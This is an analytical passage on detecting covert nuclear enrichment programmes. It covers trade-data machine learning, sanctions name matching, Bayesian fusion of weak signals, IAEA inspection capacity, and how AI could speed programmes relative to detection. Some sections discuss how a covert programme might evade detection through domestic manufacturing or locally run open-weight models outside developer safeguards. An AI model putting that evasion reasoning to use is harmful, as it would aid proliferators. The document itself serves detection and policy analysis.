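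| Method | Starting point | What it produced | Later US action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tracing in Pakistan | 55 known buyers and 36,000 shipments | 3,080 new companies of concern | At least 6 companies added to the Commerce Department's export-control list |
| Random forest | Names of known buyers | About 12,000 extra shipments, up to twice as many as before; 200 analyst hours saved | None reported |
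| Autoencoder | 4.3 million rows of trade data | 50 new leads | At least 4 companies added to the list |

The name-matching program also did well in routine use. It flagged 46 of the 6,179 new shipments in one weekly delivery, and analysts needed about an hour to check them. Two were false alarms. The team investigated one shipment and sent out a report within two days of its arrival. But the program recognises companies that are already on a list, and Arterburn and colleagues say it does poorly at finding others.

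The autoencoder's best result was a company about half an hour from an enrichment plant. There was no trace of the company's business online or in company registers, and its imports included lathes, valves and measuring instruments. The network method had missed the company because it had no recorded trade with known buyers. During the project, the Commerce Department took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers.

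### How far the results go

Sharing a supplier turned out to be weak evidence. It picked out more than 3,000 Pakistani companies, but C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020) rated only 46 as high-risk. According to the Deccan Herald, C4ADS searched more than 125 million public records for that work, which also covered India, and did not suggest that the companies it named had broken any law.

Ten companies on a government list are evidence that the methods find buyers of interest to officials, but they are not ten independent confirmations. The research started from official lists, and according to the Deccan Herald, earlier C4ADS reports had often led to action by law enforcement, so officials may have been acting on the same leads. The pilot also could not measure how many illicit buyers it missed, so its four listings from 50 leads give some information about false alarms but none about the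 probability of detection.

Both discovery methods also need known buyers to start from. Pakistan had many because it had been buying for its nuclear programme for decades, but a government starting its first secret programme might have none. The autoencoder has a related weakness. Shipments to unidentified buyers stay in the "normal" data, so the program learns to rebuild them too, much as a radiation sensor installed beside a running plant could treat the plant's emissions as background. Rare shipments may still stand out, as those of the company near the enrichment plant did.

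The study's summary predicts that "it may be impossible for a proliferator to evade detection". Its recommendations contain the weaker claim that states can no longer be confident their activities are hidden. The pilot supports the weaker claim better, and doubt alone might deter some governments. Ernest Moniz, NTI's co-chair and a former US energy secretary, stressed this deterrent value in Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021).

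Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the magazine that the study had identified "certain limited cases" where machine learning is useful. He doubted that the benefits clearly outweighed the drawbacks or that the technology was ready for wide use. He also expected buyers who knew about the method to change their behaviour. Arterburn acknowledged that no bill of lading lists a nuclear weapon component by name, and that following up a lead can take from hours to years.

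Buyers have adapted before. After Pakistan's first nuclear test in 1998, the United States listed nearly 100 organisations, most of them state-controlled. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions*, it acted against the private trading companies that bought on their behalf from 2014 onwards. Software that mapped those companies sooner could have shortened that sixteen-year gap. Arterburn and colleagues accept that governments may also restrict access to their trade records, and leave countermeasures for later work.

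### Better tools since 2021

Name matching has improved most. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) assembled 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources in 45 jurisdictions. The task was to decide whether both records in a pair described the same person, company or ship. The rule-based program previously in use had an F1 score of 91.3 per cent, while the best language model reached 99.0. A smaller model that an agency could run on its own computers reached 98.2. The rules tended to match too much, and about 15 per cent of their matches were wrong. In one case they gave a match score of 0.98 out of 1 to two Pakistani men with the same name but different fathers and identity numbers. The language models had most trouble with names written in different scripts. The F1 scores make every method look somewhat better than it is, because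 about three-quarters of the pairs were true matches and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 87.

A model also cannot catch a match that the initial name search misses. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) checked 12,200 invented bank customers against the British and EU sanctions lists. An ordinary name search picked out possible matches, and three open-weight models then cleared or escalated them. The models escalated between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule based on dates of birth. They wrongly cleared 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of the listed people whom the search had found. But the search found only 69 per cent of listed people with Arabic names in Turkish spelling, or 74 per cent with a more advanced method.

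Neither test included deliberate evasion. A purchasing network can trade through a company that has never appeared on any list, and better name matching would not detect it. Finding such a company requires either a link to something already known or unusual behaviour by the company.

The White House paper *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) describes an AI-based "Detective Border" that the US customs service is building to catch exporters who send goods through third countries to avoid tariffs. The system combines anomaly detection with link analysis, which connects companies through owners and affiliates. It also checks whether a factory could have produced what it exports, and compares the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade. The capacity check could help detect purchases for a secret nuclear program if analysts reversed it and asked whether a company that imports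 precision machines makes anything that needs them.

The same tariff work shows how noisy trade data are. The White House report reviews estimates of illegal or suspect trade that run from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year, partly because they define it differently. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) reports a gap of $112 billion between what China recorded as exports to the United States and what the United States recorded as imports from China. It adds that nobody knows how much of the shift in supply chains is illicit and how much is companies legitimately moving production. Kemp's estimate for a small centrifuge plant was $20 million, less than a five-thousandth of the $112 billion gap. Analysts have no hope of finding a nuclear buyer in totals like these, so they need records of single shipments.

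Unusual shipments are easier to find in trade records than illegal ones. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, applied several anomaly detectors to 100,000 trade records and marked 1,288 shipments as high priority, mostly because of vague descriptions and high values. The program also picked up a surge in very large shipments in early 2021 that coincided with a new American law. This shows that it can detect unusual trade, but a rush to import before new rules take effect can be legal. If the NTI pilot had flagged its 4.3 million rows at the same rate, it would have produced about 55,000 shipments to check instead of 50 leads.

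Language models can also read sources that trade databases leave out, such as tender notices, company filings and local news in languages an analyst doesn't know. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a workshop held in January 2025, finds that AI was already helping the agency to pick out relevant open-source information. It also warns of plausible but false answers and limits on the agency's computing resources, and concludes that AI cannot replace its analysts. If a model's output wrongly shows that two firms share a director, investigators could pursue an innocent firm, so somebody has to check each link against the original document.

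Some of the best evidence never appears in trade records. When a manufacturer turns down an odd enquiry, nothing ships, and only the manufacturer can report it. Albright and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to share such warnings, and recommend watch lists to detect when a country is seeking a suspicious combination of goods. American policy on this is mixed in 2026. Congress raised the budget of the Commerce Department's export-control agency by 23 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, but Powers (2026) notes in *Mind the Gap* that the department is engaging less with industry.

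Smuggling can succeed on a large scale even when the product is distinctive and governments are looking for it, as it has with advanced AI chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Outsiders noticed trade on that scale, but a small enrichment plant would require far fewer shipments.

### Making the parts at home

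All these methods need transactions to analyse, and a state that made its own centrifuge parts would avoid the most revealing ones. The Stanley Center (2019) points out that one 3D printer can produce a vast range of shapes, so a single machine or facility can replace several. If AI also helped to plan the work and catch faulty parts, a general-purpose factory might make much of what earlier programmes ordered abroad, and foreign suppliers would not see those suspicious orders.

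Bayes' rule shows how much evidence this would remove. Suppose that a weapons programme is certain to buy both a specialised part and a machine tool, and that one ordinary manufacturer in 10,000 buys the part and one in 20 buys the tool. An order for the part then multiplies the odds that the buyer belongs to such a programme by 10,000, but an order for the tool multiplies them by only 20.

Imported uranium would still stand out, because few businesses outside the nuclear industry buy it by the tonne and the IAEA regularly monitors the trade. But a state with its own deposits doesn't need to import it, and once a stock is inside a country it can stay hidden for a long time, as Syria's 73 tonnes did.

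Machine tools are harder to judge. Physics Today gives computer-controlled milling machines as an example of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses and whose export the United States restricts and watches closely. A newcomer that has to import a whole workshop of them may attract attention. A country with a car or aircraft industry may already own all it needs, or can give a truthful civilian reason for buying more. Trade archives help a little, because an analyst who later suspects a factory can look up how its owner equipped it.

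A factory also has to keep buying materials, so it creates more records over time. The high-strength steel used in some centrifuges is under export control, but ordinary manufacturers buy such materials too, and the IAEA checks carbon fibre only case by case. If a secret programme bought materials instead of finished parts, the evidence would therefore be in purchases of goods that receive less routine attention.

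Trade in ordinary goods can still give some indication of a country's proliferation risk. Lee, Lim and Yim (2026), in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, used machine learning to predict this risk from what countries trade. The most informative category was explosives for signalling, followed by certain inorganic chemicals and a common type of pump. These patterns may partly reflect how industrialised or heavily armed a country is, and there are few cases to learn from because few countries have sought nuclear weapons. At best, the patterns can help identify a country that deserves a closer look, but not a company or a building.

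Albright and colleagues expected even developed countries to keep buying some high-technology goods abroad, because world markets are so connected that governments often don't try to make everything themselves. But their forecast covered the five to ten years after 2013, when buying was usually easier than making. Automated factories would make production at home easier, and better trade analysis would make buying abroad riskier. Exposing more purchasing networks could therefore push capable states towards domestic production, which leaves the fewest trade records. The same pressure would delay a country with weak industry, giving others more time to notice its efforts.

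Outsiders see much less of the trade inside a country, since a sale between two domestic companies needs no customs declaration. Public tenders fill part of the gap in open societies. C4ADS used them to identify 222 companies that had contracted with Indian nuclear facilities not under international oversight. But India has tested nuclear weapons openly, and a government hiding a programme would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers.

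Arterburn and colleagues see the promise of trade data in countries that want a nuclear programme but lack the capacity to create one, as Pakistan, Libya and Iran did when they dealt with Khan. An industrial state with its own uranium could probably keep most of its purchases out of foreign records even without AI. AI would make the most difference to states in between, which have competent engineers but factories that can't make everything they need. If automated workshops let them make more of the missing parts themselves, analysts would have fewer orders to find.

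## Combining weak signals, false alarms and the capacity to check them

A plain industrial hall is not suspicious, and neither is a company that imports a few precision machines. But an analyst would want to know more if the company owns the hall, sells nothing that needs the machines and has hired two former nuclear engineers. Intelligence fusion means combining such clues from different sources into one judgement about a site. It matters most for centrifuge plants, because each method of detecting them gives weak evidence on its own. AI could examine many more sites and records than people can. But hidden plants are so rare that most of the sites a search picks out will be false alarms, and people will have to check them.

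### How the evidence adds up

Analysts first have to establish that an image, a shipping record and a company filing concern the same site. They can then apply Bayes' rule to each piece of evidence in turn, just as they would to a single image. Statisticians call the factor by which each piece changes the odds its likelihood ratio. If the sources are independent, the ratios simply multiply:

odds after = odds before × ratio for source 1 × ratio for source 2 × …

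Three independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, together multiply the odds by 1,000. Independent here means that a false alarm from one source at an innocent site doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely, and that a detection from one source at a real plant doesn't make a detection from another more likely.

### Two plants among a million sites

Suppose a region has one million industrial sites, two of which hide enrichment plants. A first screen, perhaps of satellite images, flags 99 per cent of hidden plants and 0.1 per cent of innocent sites. It will probably flag both plants, along with about 1,000 innocent sites. An analyst who picked a flagged site at random would have about a one in 500 chance of picking a plant. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that any method performs this well on real hidden plants.

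A second, independent source, perhaps trade records, flags 95 per cent of plants and 1 per cent of innocent sites. Applied to the sites the first screen flagged, it leaves about 10 innocent sites and, on average, 1.9 plants. A site that both sources flag therefore has about a 16 per cent chance of being a plant. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 500,000 by the two sources' likelihood ratios, 990 and 95, produces odds of about 0.19 to 1.

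With ten million sites and still only two plants, the same sources leave about 100 innocent sites flagged, and a flagged site has about a 2 per cent chance of being a plant. The chance is lower because each source, though as accurate as before, has ten times as many opportunities to be wrong. With a million sites, a first screen that caught every plant would hardly change the 16 per cent figure, whereas cutting the screen's false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise the figure to 65 per cent.

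Requiring both sources to agree also loses some plants. Each plant has a 94 per cent chance of being flagged by both, so there is a 12 per cent chance that the search misses at least one of the two plants. Analysts who followed up every site flagged by either source would almost never miss a plant, but they would have about 11,000 innocent sites to check. If a third independent source also had to agree, and it caught 90 per cent of plants and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites, about 94 per cent of flagged sites would be real plants, but the chance of missing at least one plant would rise to 28 per cent. Keeping each source's full score, instead of a yes or no, reduces this trade-off because a very strong signal from one source can make up for a weak one from another.

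Knowing where to look can help as much as adding another sensor. If a country has 10,000 industrial sites and one of them is a hidden plant, a site that both original sources flag will be that plant about 90 per cent of the time. If there is only a one in ten chance that the country has a hidden plant, the figure is still nearly 50 per cent. This is an argument for planning inspections around what is known about each state as a whole. The European Union supports this approach, which is called the state-level concept.

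In the same country, a search that found nothing would reduce the chance of a hidden plant from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent, provided that the sources catch as many plants as assumed. That assumption would be very hard to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method catches at least 95 per cent of hidden plants, testers would have to try it on 59 plants, and it would have to catch every one. The public record of covert programmes contains seven discoveries, and several of those were not enrichment plants. False alarm rates are much easier to measure because there are plenty of innocent factories to test.

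### When both sources make the same mistake

The estimate of ten false alarms depends on the two sources making unrelated errors. But a factory that makes aircraft parts may have a high fence, run day and night and import precision machines, so it could look suspicious in both satellite images and trade records for the same innocent reason. The table shows how the number of false alarms rises as the second source flags more of the innocent sites that the first has flagged.

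| Share of the first screen's false alarms that the second source repeats | False alarms left among one million sites | Chance that a flagged site is real | False alarms left among ten million sites | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent) | 10 | 16 per cent | 100 | 2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 100 | 2 per cent | 1,000 | 0.2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 500 | 0.4 per cent | 5,000 | 0.04 per cent |
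| 100 per cent | 1,000 | 0.2 per cent | 10,000 | 0.02 per cent |

Even a weak correlation between the two sources' false alarms can have this effect. In the second row, it is only about 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match, and testers could easily overlook it. Analysts who assumed the false alarms were independent would then believe that a flagged site had a 16 per cent chance of being real when the true figure was 2 per cent.

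Sources can also miss the same plants, since a government that hides its construction carefully will probably hide its purchases carefully too. This matters most to analysts who follow up an alarm from either source. They would miss only one plant in 2,000 if the sources' errors were independent, but one in 100 if the second source missed every plant that the first missed.

*Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that used sensor data from the MINOS project to estimate the power level of a research reactor at Oak Ridge. The researchers used a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies likelihood ratios as though all the sensors were independent. Adding a type of sensor that supplied different information generally helped, but adding one that closely tracked another generally made the results worse, as one would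 expect when a program counts the same evidence twice. The best combination used heat, electromagnetic signals and released gases. The test was small, with only five periods when the reactor ran at intermediate power, and the team used four of them for training.

A Bayesian network can reduce double counting because it maps which facts cause which observations. If a busy shift explains both the heat and the traffic at a factory, the network need not count them as separate signs of a weapons programme. Borders and colleagues report that research funded by the US government found this kind of structure more promising than giving a program all the data and hoping it would find a pattern. However, the map has to be right, and specialists have to draw much of it from experience because there are so few hidden plants to learn from.

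Background knowledge can also make up for missing measurements. Another Oak Ridge team tried to follow a moving radioactive source with six detectors, at most one of which picked up a significant signal at any time. In a simulation, three models fitted the readings equally well, but two produced unrealistic routes. The third also used information about how fast a vehicle can travel and where the roads are, and recovered the true path.

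### What the American laboratories found difficult

More than 250 people from American national laboratories, universities and government agencies attended the workshop in February 2021. The organisers named four obstacles. Signals are faint and the background is noisy, real examples are rare, and AI systems encounter conditions that were missing from their training. Governments also want to detect a nuclear programme early, which may require signs that nobody has yet identified.

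A project to track shielded nuclear material between two Oak Ridge buildings illustrates the first. Many other vehicles used the site, and some, including the laundry truck, also gave off detectable radiation, so the researchers had to find a feature of the radiation specific to the shielded container. They could do this because they knew what the container was made of and could check their results against records of known shipments, which nobody searching for a secret plant would have.

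When events are rare, it is easy to find meaningless patterns. One team used construction permits to predict alerts from radiation sensors, and excavation was among the best predictors. Borders and colleagues comment that the link between excavation and the alerts remained unclear and could be chance. The risk grows with the amount of data. If analysts compared a few known plants with ordinary factories on 10,000 irrelevant features, and accepted any difference that had less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, they would expect to accept about 500 meaningless differences.

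Programs also learn shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Another project used neural networks to detect from a building's electrical data whether a pump was running. Because buildings contain different equipment, a network can learn to recognise the building instead of the pump, much as image software can learn to recognise a plant's surroundings instead of the plant. Training the networks to ignore differences between buildings reduced their errors by 25 per cent.

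The workshop's speakers also differed on how many false alarms a detection system should raise. The opening speaker stressed that its results could inform diplomacy, economic measures or military operations, which leaves "little tolerance for false positives". A speaker from the Energy Department's intelligence office said that analysts usually prefer a program that misses as little as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. A system that works in stages can meet both needs. The first screen can raise a thousand false alarms as long as later checks remove nearly all of them before anyone accuses a government.

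General-purpose models have since eased the shortage of training examples, but not the shortage of hidden plants on which to test them.

### What AI analysts could add

The case for AI analysts is strongest at the middle stage. One person spending a working day on each of the first screen's 1,000 false alarms would need four or five years, or more than forty if the screen covered ten million sites. A large team of AI agents could do the work in days and repeat it whenever new records arrived. They could read each company's filings, tenders and local news, look for an innocent explanation and list what was still missing. If this ruled out nine-tenths of the false alarms that remain after both sources are used, without ruling out any real plants, the share of flagged sites that are real in the one-million-site example would rise from 16 to about 65 per cent.

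Whether such a gain is realistic depends on what the records contain. An industrial firm that sells openly to thousands of customers leaves plenty of evidence of what it makes, so an AI analyst could clear it quickly. A small private supplier in a country with few public records might look the same as a front company, even to a careful analyst. AI analysts would therefore clear many innocent sites in open economies but fewer in closed ones.

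A thousand AI analysts that are copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little stronger as evidence than one copy's answer. The same model may also read a shipping record less neutrally after processing a suspicious satellite image, which would create the kind of correlation shown in the table. Agencies can reduce these risks by using unrelated models, keeping each one's evidence separate until the end and testing the whole process on factories they already know are not making weapons material.

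AI analysts could make combined signals much more informative where useful evidence already exists but nobody has time to read it. They would add little where a plant leaves hardly any evidence or where all the sources react to the same innocent features. In those cases, a new source with unrelated errors would help more than better analysis of the existing ones.

Informants are often such a source, but they become scarcer as production needs fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plant has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it during its lifetime, independently of the others. The chance that somebody exposes it is then 78 per cent with 300 people and 22 per cent with 50. The individual chance might be lower in a small team chosen for its loyalty, but each member may also know more about the whole project, so a single defector could reveal more. Losing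 informants would also weaken other methods, because a tip that names a country or a building leaves satellites and inspectors with far fewer places to examine. AI cannot easily make up for this, since a person can report conversations and intentions that never appear in any record.

### Whether automated factories give better cover

More factories would mean more false alarms, but that alone would give a secret plant only limited protection. In the example, going from one million sites to ten million lowers the chance that a flagged site is a secret plant from 16 to 2 per cent. A third, independent source that caught 90 per cent of plants could restore the chance to about 16 per cent even if it wrongly flagged 9 per cent of innocent sites, although the search would miss more plants. Automation may also raise output by keeping existing factories busier, so the number of factories may not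 grow tenfold. And new factories in one country do little to hide a plant in another if analysts already know which country to search.

A growing resemblance between innocent sites and secret plants is a greater threat to detection. A small workforce, steady electricity use and a hall full of precision machines may be unusual today but normal in an automated economy. If ten times as many innocent sites resembled a plant in images, and ten times as many did in trade records, one million sites would produce about 1,000 false alarms after both checks instead of 10. Ten million sites would produce about 10,000, and only one flagged site in 5,000 would be a secret plant. A third source might not make up for this, because the same change in industry could make it less reliable too.

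The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied how far this kind of resemblance obstructs arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article about verifying limits on AI development, draws on their distinction between distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. A missile silo is fairly easy to identify as military, but a fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and its building may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

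Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also used throughout a country's armed forces and industries, a close look risks exposing more of that country's other secrets. According to Vaynman and Volpe, nuclear technology has the first problem but little of the second. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so a visit to a nuclear site reveals little about a country's other forces or industries. They argue that this helps to explain why states accepted such intrusive nuclear inspections.

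Automated factories could reduce that advantage. The technology for making fissile material would remain as specialised as before, but general-purpose factories might be able to make centrifuge parts, or a plant producing fissile material might go unnoticed among many such factories. Inspectors would then need to visit places that also make cars, electronics or drones, and governments with nothing to hide would have stronger reasons to object.

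Inspectors who get inside a factory have a much easier task than analysts studying satellite images, because an ordinary automated factory should have no enriched uranium on its walls. Daley's remedy for the secrecy problem, which he calls filterability, suits this case fairly well. He wants monitoring to separate whether a state is complying from anything else it might reveal, and to let the inspected state verify what inspectors collected and kept. A laboratory could test a factory's samples only for uranium and report nothing about its production methods. Inspectors would still see some of the building, so some disclosure would be unavoidable.

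Daley also warns that stronger analysis can make governments less willing to share data. A power record that seems harmless today might reveal military production once an AI system combines it with satellite images and hiring records. A government that fears this will release less. Others will then be less sure that it is complying and ask for closer inspections. His example is a treaty on AI training, but the same problem would arise if inspectors asked for electricity records or machine logs from thousands of factories.

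### Who would check the alarms

According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples. It also verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. Much of this work covers material and sites that states have declared, so only part of the agency's capacity is available to check alarms elsewhere.

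The closest match to checking an alarm is complementary access, the short-notice visits that the Additional Protocol allows, in some cases with as little as two hours' warning. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives 183 of these visits among 3,011 field verifications that year. Visiting the dozen sites left in the one-million example would add about 7 per cent to the IAEA's 2018 total of short-notice visits. Visiting a hundred sites would add more than half, and visiting a thousand would take more than five times as many short-notice visits as the agency made that year.

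The other resources would run short too. Buying two new images of each of 1,000 sites would add up to about 70 per cent of the number the agency acquired in 2025, and taking even one sample at each site would roughly double its total number of samples. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. The agency carries out about 3,000 verifications in a typical year, which works out at nearly five days each, so 1,000 extra visits of that length would increase time in the field by about a third.

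The inspection workload at declared sites is growing as well. The IAEA reported carrying out verification at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, and expected the workload to keep rising as more countries turn to nuclear power. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that the head of the agency's safeguards department described the operating environment as more financially strained than ever. AI could free some inspectors from routine review of images and camera footage, but inspectors would still have to travel to a suspect building.

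Money would not remove every limit, since about a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements have no Additional Protocol in force. Even at declared sites, the IAEA may depend on a government's cooperation. In January 2026 it told Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material (IAEA, 2026).

National intelligence services can investigate alarms without asking permission, and the largest probably have far more analysts and images than the IAEA. They do not publish how many leads they can follow. They could use their own sources to shorten a long list of alarms and give the agency the few that remain, much as they have often given it tips. This would save inspectors' time, but other governments would have to trust a list based on evidence they might never see.

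The number of false alarms to check may also fall after the first year. If the same aircraft-parts factory sets off an alarm every month, inspectors need to clear it only once and can then concentrate on new or changed sites. If 5 per cent of sites each year are new or have changed enough to need another look, the 1,000 false alarms from the first screen would fall to about 50 a year. Automated factories could make this drop smaller, because one that can switch products quickly may need checking again much sooner.

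Governments may also limit inspections for political reasons. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a visit could provide reassurance, but it would also give inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

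Under similar quotas, the searches in the example would have very different chances of success. If the list had ten innocent sites and two plants, and inspectors could not rank them, three visits would have a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one plant and seven would have an 85 per cent chance. If the list had 100 innocent sites and the same two plants, seven visits would have only about a 13 per cent chance.

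## Speed of production, speed of detection and who adopts AI first

A list of suspect sites helps only if inspectors reach the right one before the plant has made enough material for a bomb. The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the rate at which outsiders discover such programmes, multiplied by how long the programme runs. If AI shortens the time needed to build a plant, outsiders must detect programmes faster to have the same chance of catching one.

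### Rate times duration

Suppose outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of discovering a covert programme in each year it runs. A one-year programme then has a 70 per cent chance of staying hidden, while a five-year programme has only a 17 per cent chance, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17.

When both sides speed up, it is easier to calculate the chance of discovery *P* from a rate *r* and a duration *T* in years:

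*P* = 1 − e⁻ʳᵀ

Here e is a constant, about 2.72. A 30 per cent chance each year corresponds to a rate of about 0.36 a year, or one discovery every 2.8 years on average. The formula uses only the product of *r* and *T*, so the odds stay the same if, for example, the rate doubles and the duration halves. The table starts from the same illustrative 30 per cent.

| Speed of detection | Five-year programme | Two-and-a-half-year programme | One-year programme |
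|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 83 per cent | 59 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Twice as fast | 97 per cent | 83 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Three times as fast | Over 99 per cent | 93 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Five times as fast | Over 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 83 per cent |

If detection becomes three times as fast and programmes take half as long, the chance of discovery rises from 83 to 93 per cent. If programmes take a fifth as long, detection has to become five times as fast to keep the chance at 83 per cent.

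The public record suggests a starting rate of detection well below 30 per cent a year. Iraq's enrichment programme, North Korea's plutonium programme and the programmes of Libya, Iran and Syria stayed hidden for a combined 44 years or so. Five discoveries in 44 years is a rate of about 11 per cent a year. At that rate, outsiders would find a five-year programme only 43 per cent of the time. Tripling the speed of detection while halving the programme's length would raise the chance to 57 per cent. The estimate is rough. Using the dates of any earlier, secret discoveries instead of the public ones would raise it, and including programmes that nobody found would lower it.

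The formula also assumes that every year is equally risky and that progress on both sides is smooth. But some of the risk comes from particular events, such as ordering parts or digging foundations, that a faster programme still has to go through. If half of the risk in the five-year example came from such events and half from the passing of time, squeezing the programme into one year would cut the chance of discovery to 66 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if all the risk depended on time.

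Krypton-85 from reprocessing is an extreme case, because the amount released depends on how much plutonium the plant separates, regardless of how long that takes. In Schoeppner's calculations, finding a plant that separates a significant quantity in a month takes fewer air samples a day than finding one that needs a year. Working faster therefore does little to hide reprocessing. It does most to hide centrifuge plants, whose discovery has often depended on somebody eventually talking.

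Delays in checking leads matter more for shorter programmes. If analysts and inspectors need six months to confirm a lead, only leads that arrive at least six months before the programme ends can help. In the 30 per cent example, this delay lowers the chance of catching a five-year programme in time from 83 to 80 per cent, and a one-year programme from 30 to 16 per cent. Cutting the delay to one month would raise the one-year figure to 28 per cent. AI analysts who resolve doubtful cases quickly could therefore help a great deal against a fast programme, even if they never found a new lead.

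### Timeliness goals

Under most safeguards agreements, the IAEA already aims for timely detection if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors turn these aims into timeliness goals, which set how soon after a diversion they should be able to detect it. The goals are tighter for material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, so inspectors need to check separated plutonium more often than natural uranium.

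Large enrichment plants strain this system even without AI. A commercial plant that fuels dozens of power stations has far more capacity than a small weapons programme needs, so inspectors would have little time to react if its operator misused it. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calls this a substantial challenge to timely detection. It recommends instruments that work without an inspector present and could alert the agency quickly, but warns that their false alarm rates must be extraordinarily low.

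Ten years later, the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still lists real-time detection of highly enriched uranium production at declared plants among the abilities the agency needs outside help to develop or improve. Machine learning might help by distinguishing real changes in a plant's output from sensor faults. Declared plants are a good place to try this because they supply years of normal readings to learn from.

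To decide how closely to check for hidden plants, IAEA staff map each route by which a state could obtain weapons material and estimate how long it would take, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped them define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. Staff then class each route as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). Faster routes get more frequent and more intensive checks, especially if they involve enrichment, reprocessing or material close to weapons use.

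This lets the agency respond if AI speeds up production, but only if it keeps the estimates current. If AI cut a state's route from six years to under two, the state would belong in the most closely watched group, but the agency would keep treating that route as a distant risk until it revised the estimate. Staff reassess each state's technical capabilities in enrichment, reactors and reprocessing from time to time. They would also have to judge how much AI adds to those capabilities, which nobody has measured.

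By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the method to only 45 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol in force and a finding that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still adapting the method for states without a protocol, where inspectors have the least access to undeclared places. In almost all of the 45, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell, and the agency wanted to make the change within its existing resources. If AI moved many states into the near-term group at once, the agency would have to find more inspectors or accept weaker coverage.

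The agency also draws its formal conclusion about each state once a year. Its analysts collect information daily and can raise a concern at any time, but a one-year programme could begin and end between two conclusions.

### Who gets useful AI first

The calculation so far assumes that AI reaches both sides at the same time. Suppose instead that AI halves the length of a programme three years before it triples the speed of detection. On the illustrative figures, a programme that starts at the beginning of that gap finishes before detection improves, and outsiders have a 59 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 83 per cent before AI and 93 per cent once AI has sped up detection too. If detection improves first, the chance of finding a five-year programme is over 99 per cent until AI shortens programmes as well. A later search of old images and trade records may expose a plant built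 before detection improved, but perhaps only after it has made enough material for a bomb.

Some facts favour the side hiding production. Commercial AI spreads quickly, and a government office can start using a new model on the day a company releases it. A covert programme has reason to avoid a foreign company's servers, where its questions might reveal it, but it could run open-weight models on its own computers. The best of these trail the best closed models by only months. That delay matters little to a programme that lasts years, and staff can switch to a better open-weight model whenever one appears.

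Leading developers restrict help with nuclear weapons, but they cannot oversee a model that runs on someone else's computers. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a think tank's summary of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, says that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. It adds that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

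Even when an AI model runs on its developer's own servers, restrictions work best against questions that are plainly about weapons. A weapons programme's engineers would also want help with planning and faulty machinery, as any manufacturer does, and a developer that refused all such requests would lose most of its industrial customers. Students, reactor operators and safeguards inspectors have good reasons to ask about enrichment too. A developer looking for a weapons programme among its users would therefore get many false alarms for each real case, as would an analyst looking for a secret plant among a million factories.

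Developers have also paid less attention to nuclear weapons than to biological ones. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, found little contact between AI developers and nuclear security experts, and suggested that the need for specialist and classified knowledge may explain the neglect. Their project was the workshop series that the Frontier Model Forum also drew on, so it covered theft and sabotage but not how a model should treat a state that wants to make its own material.

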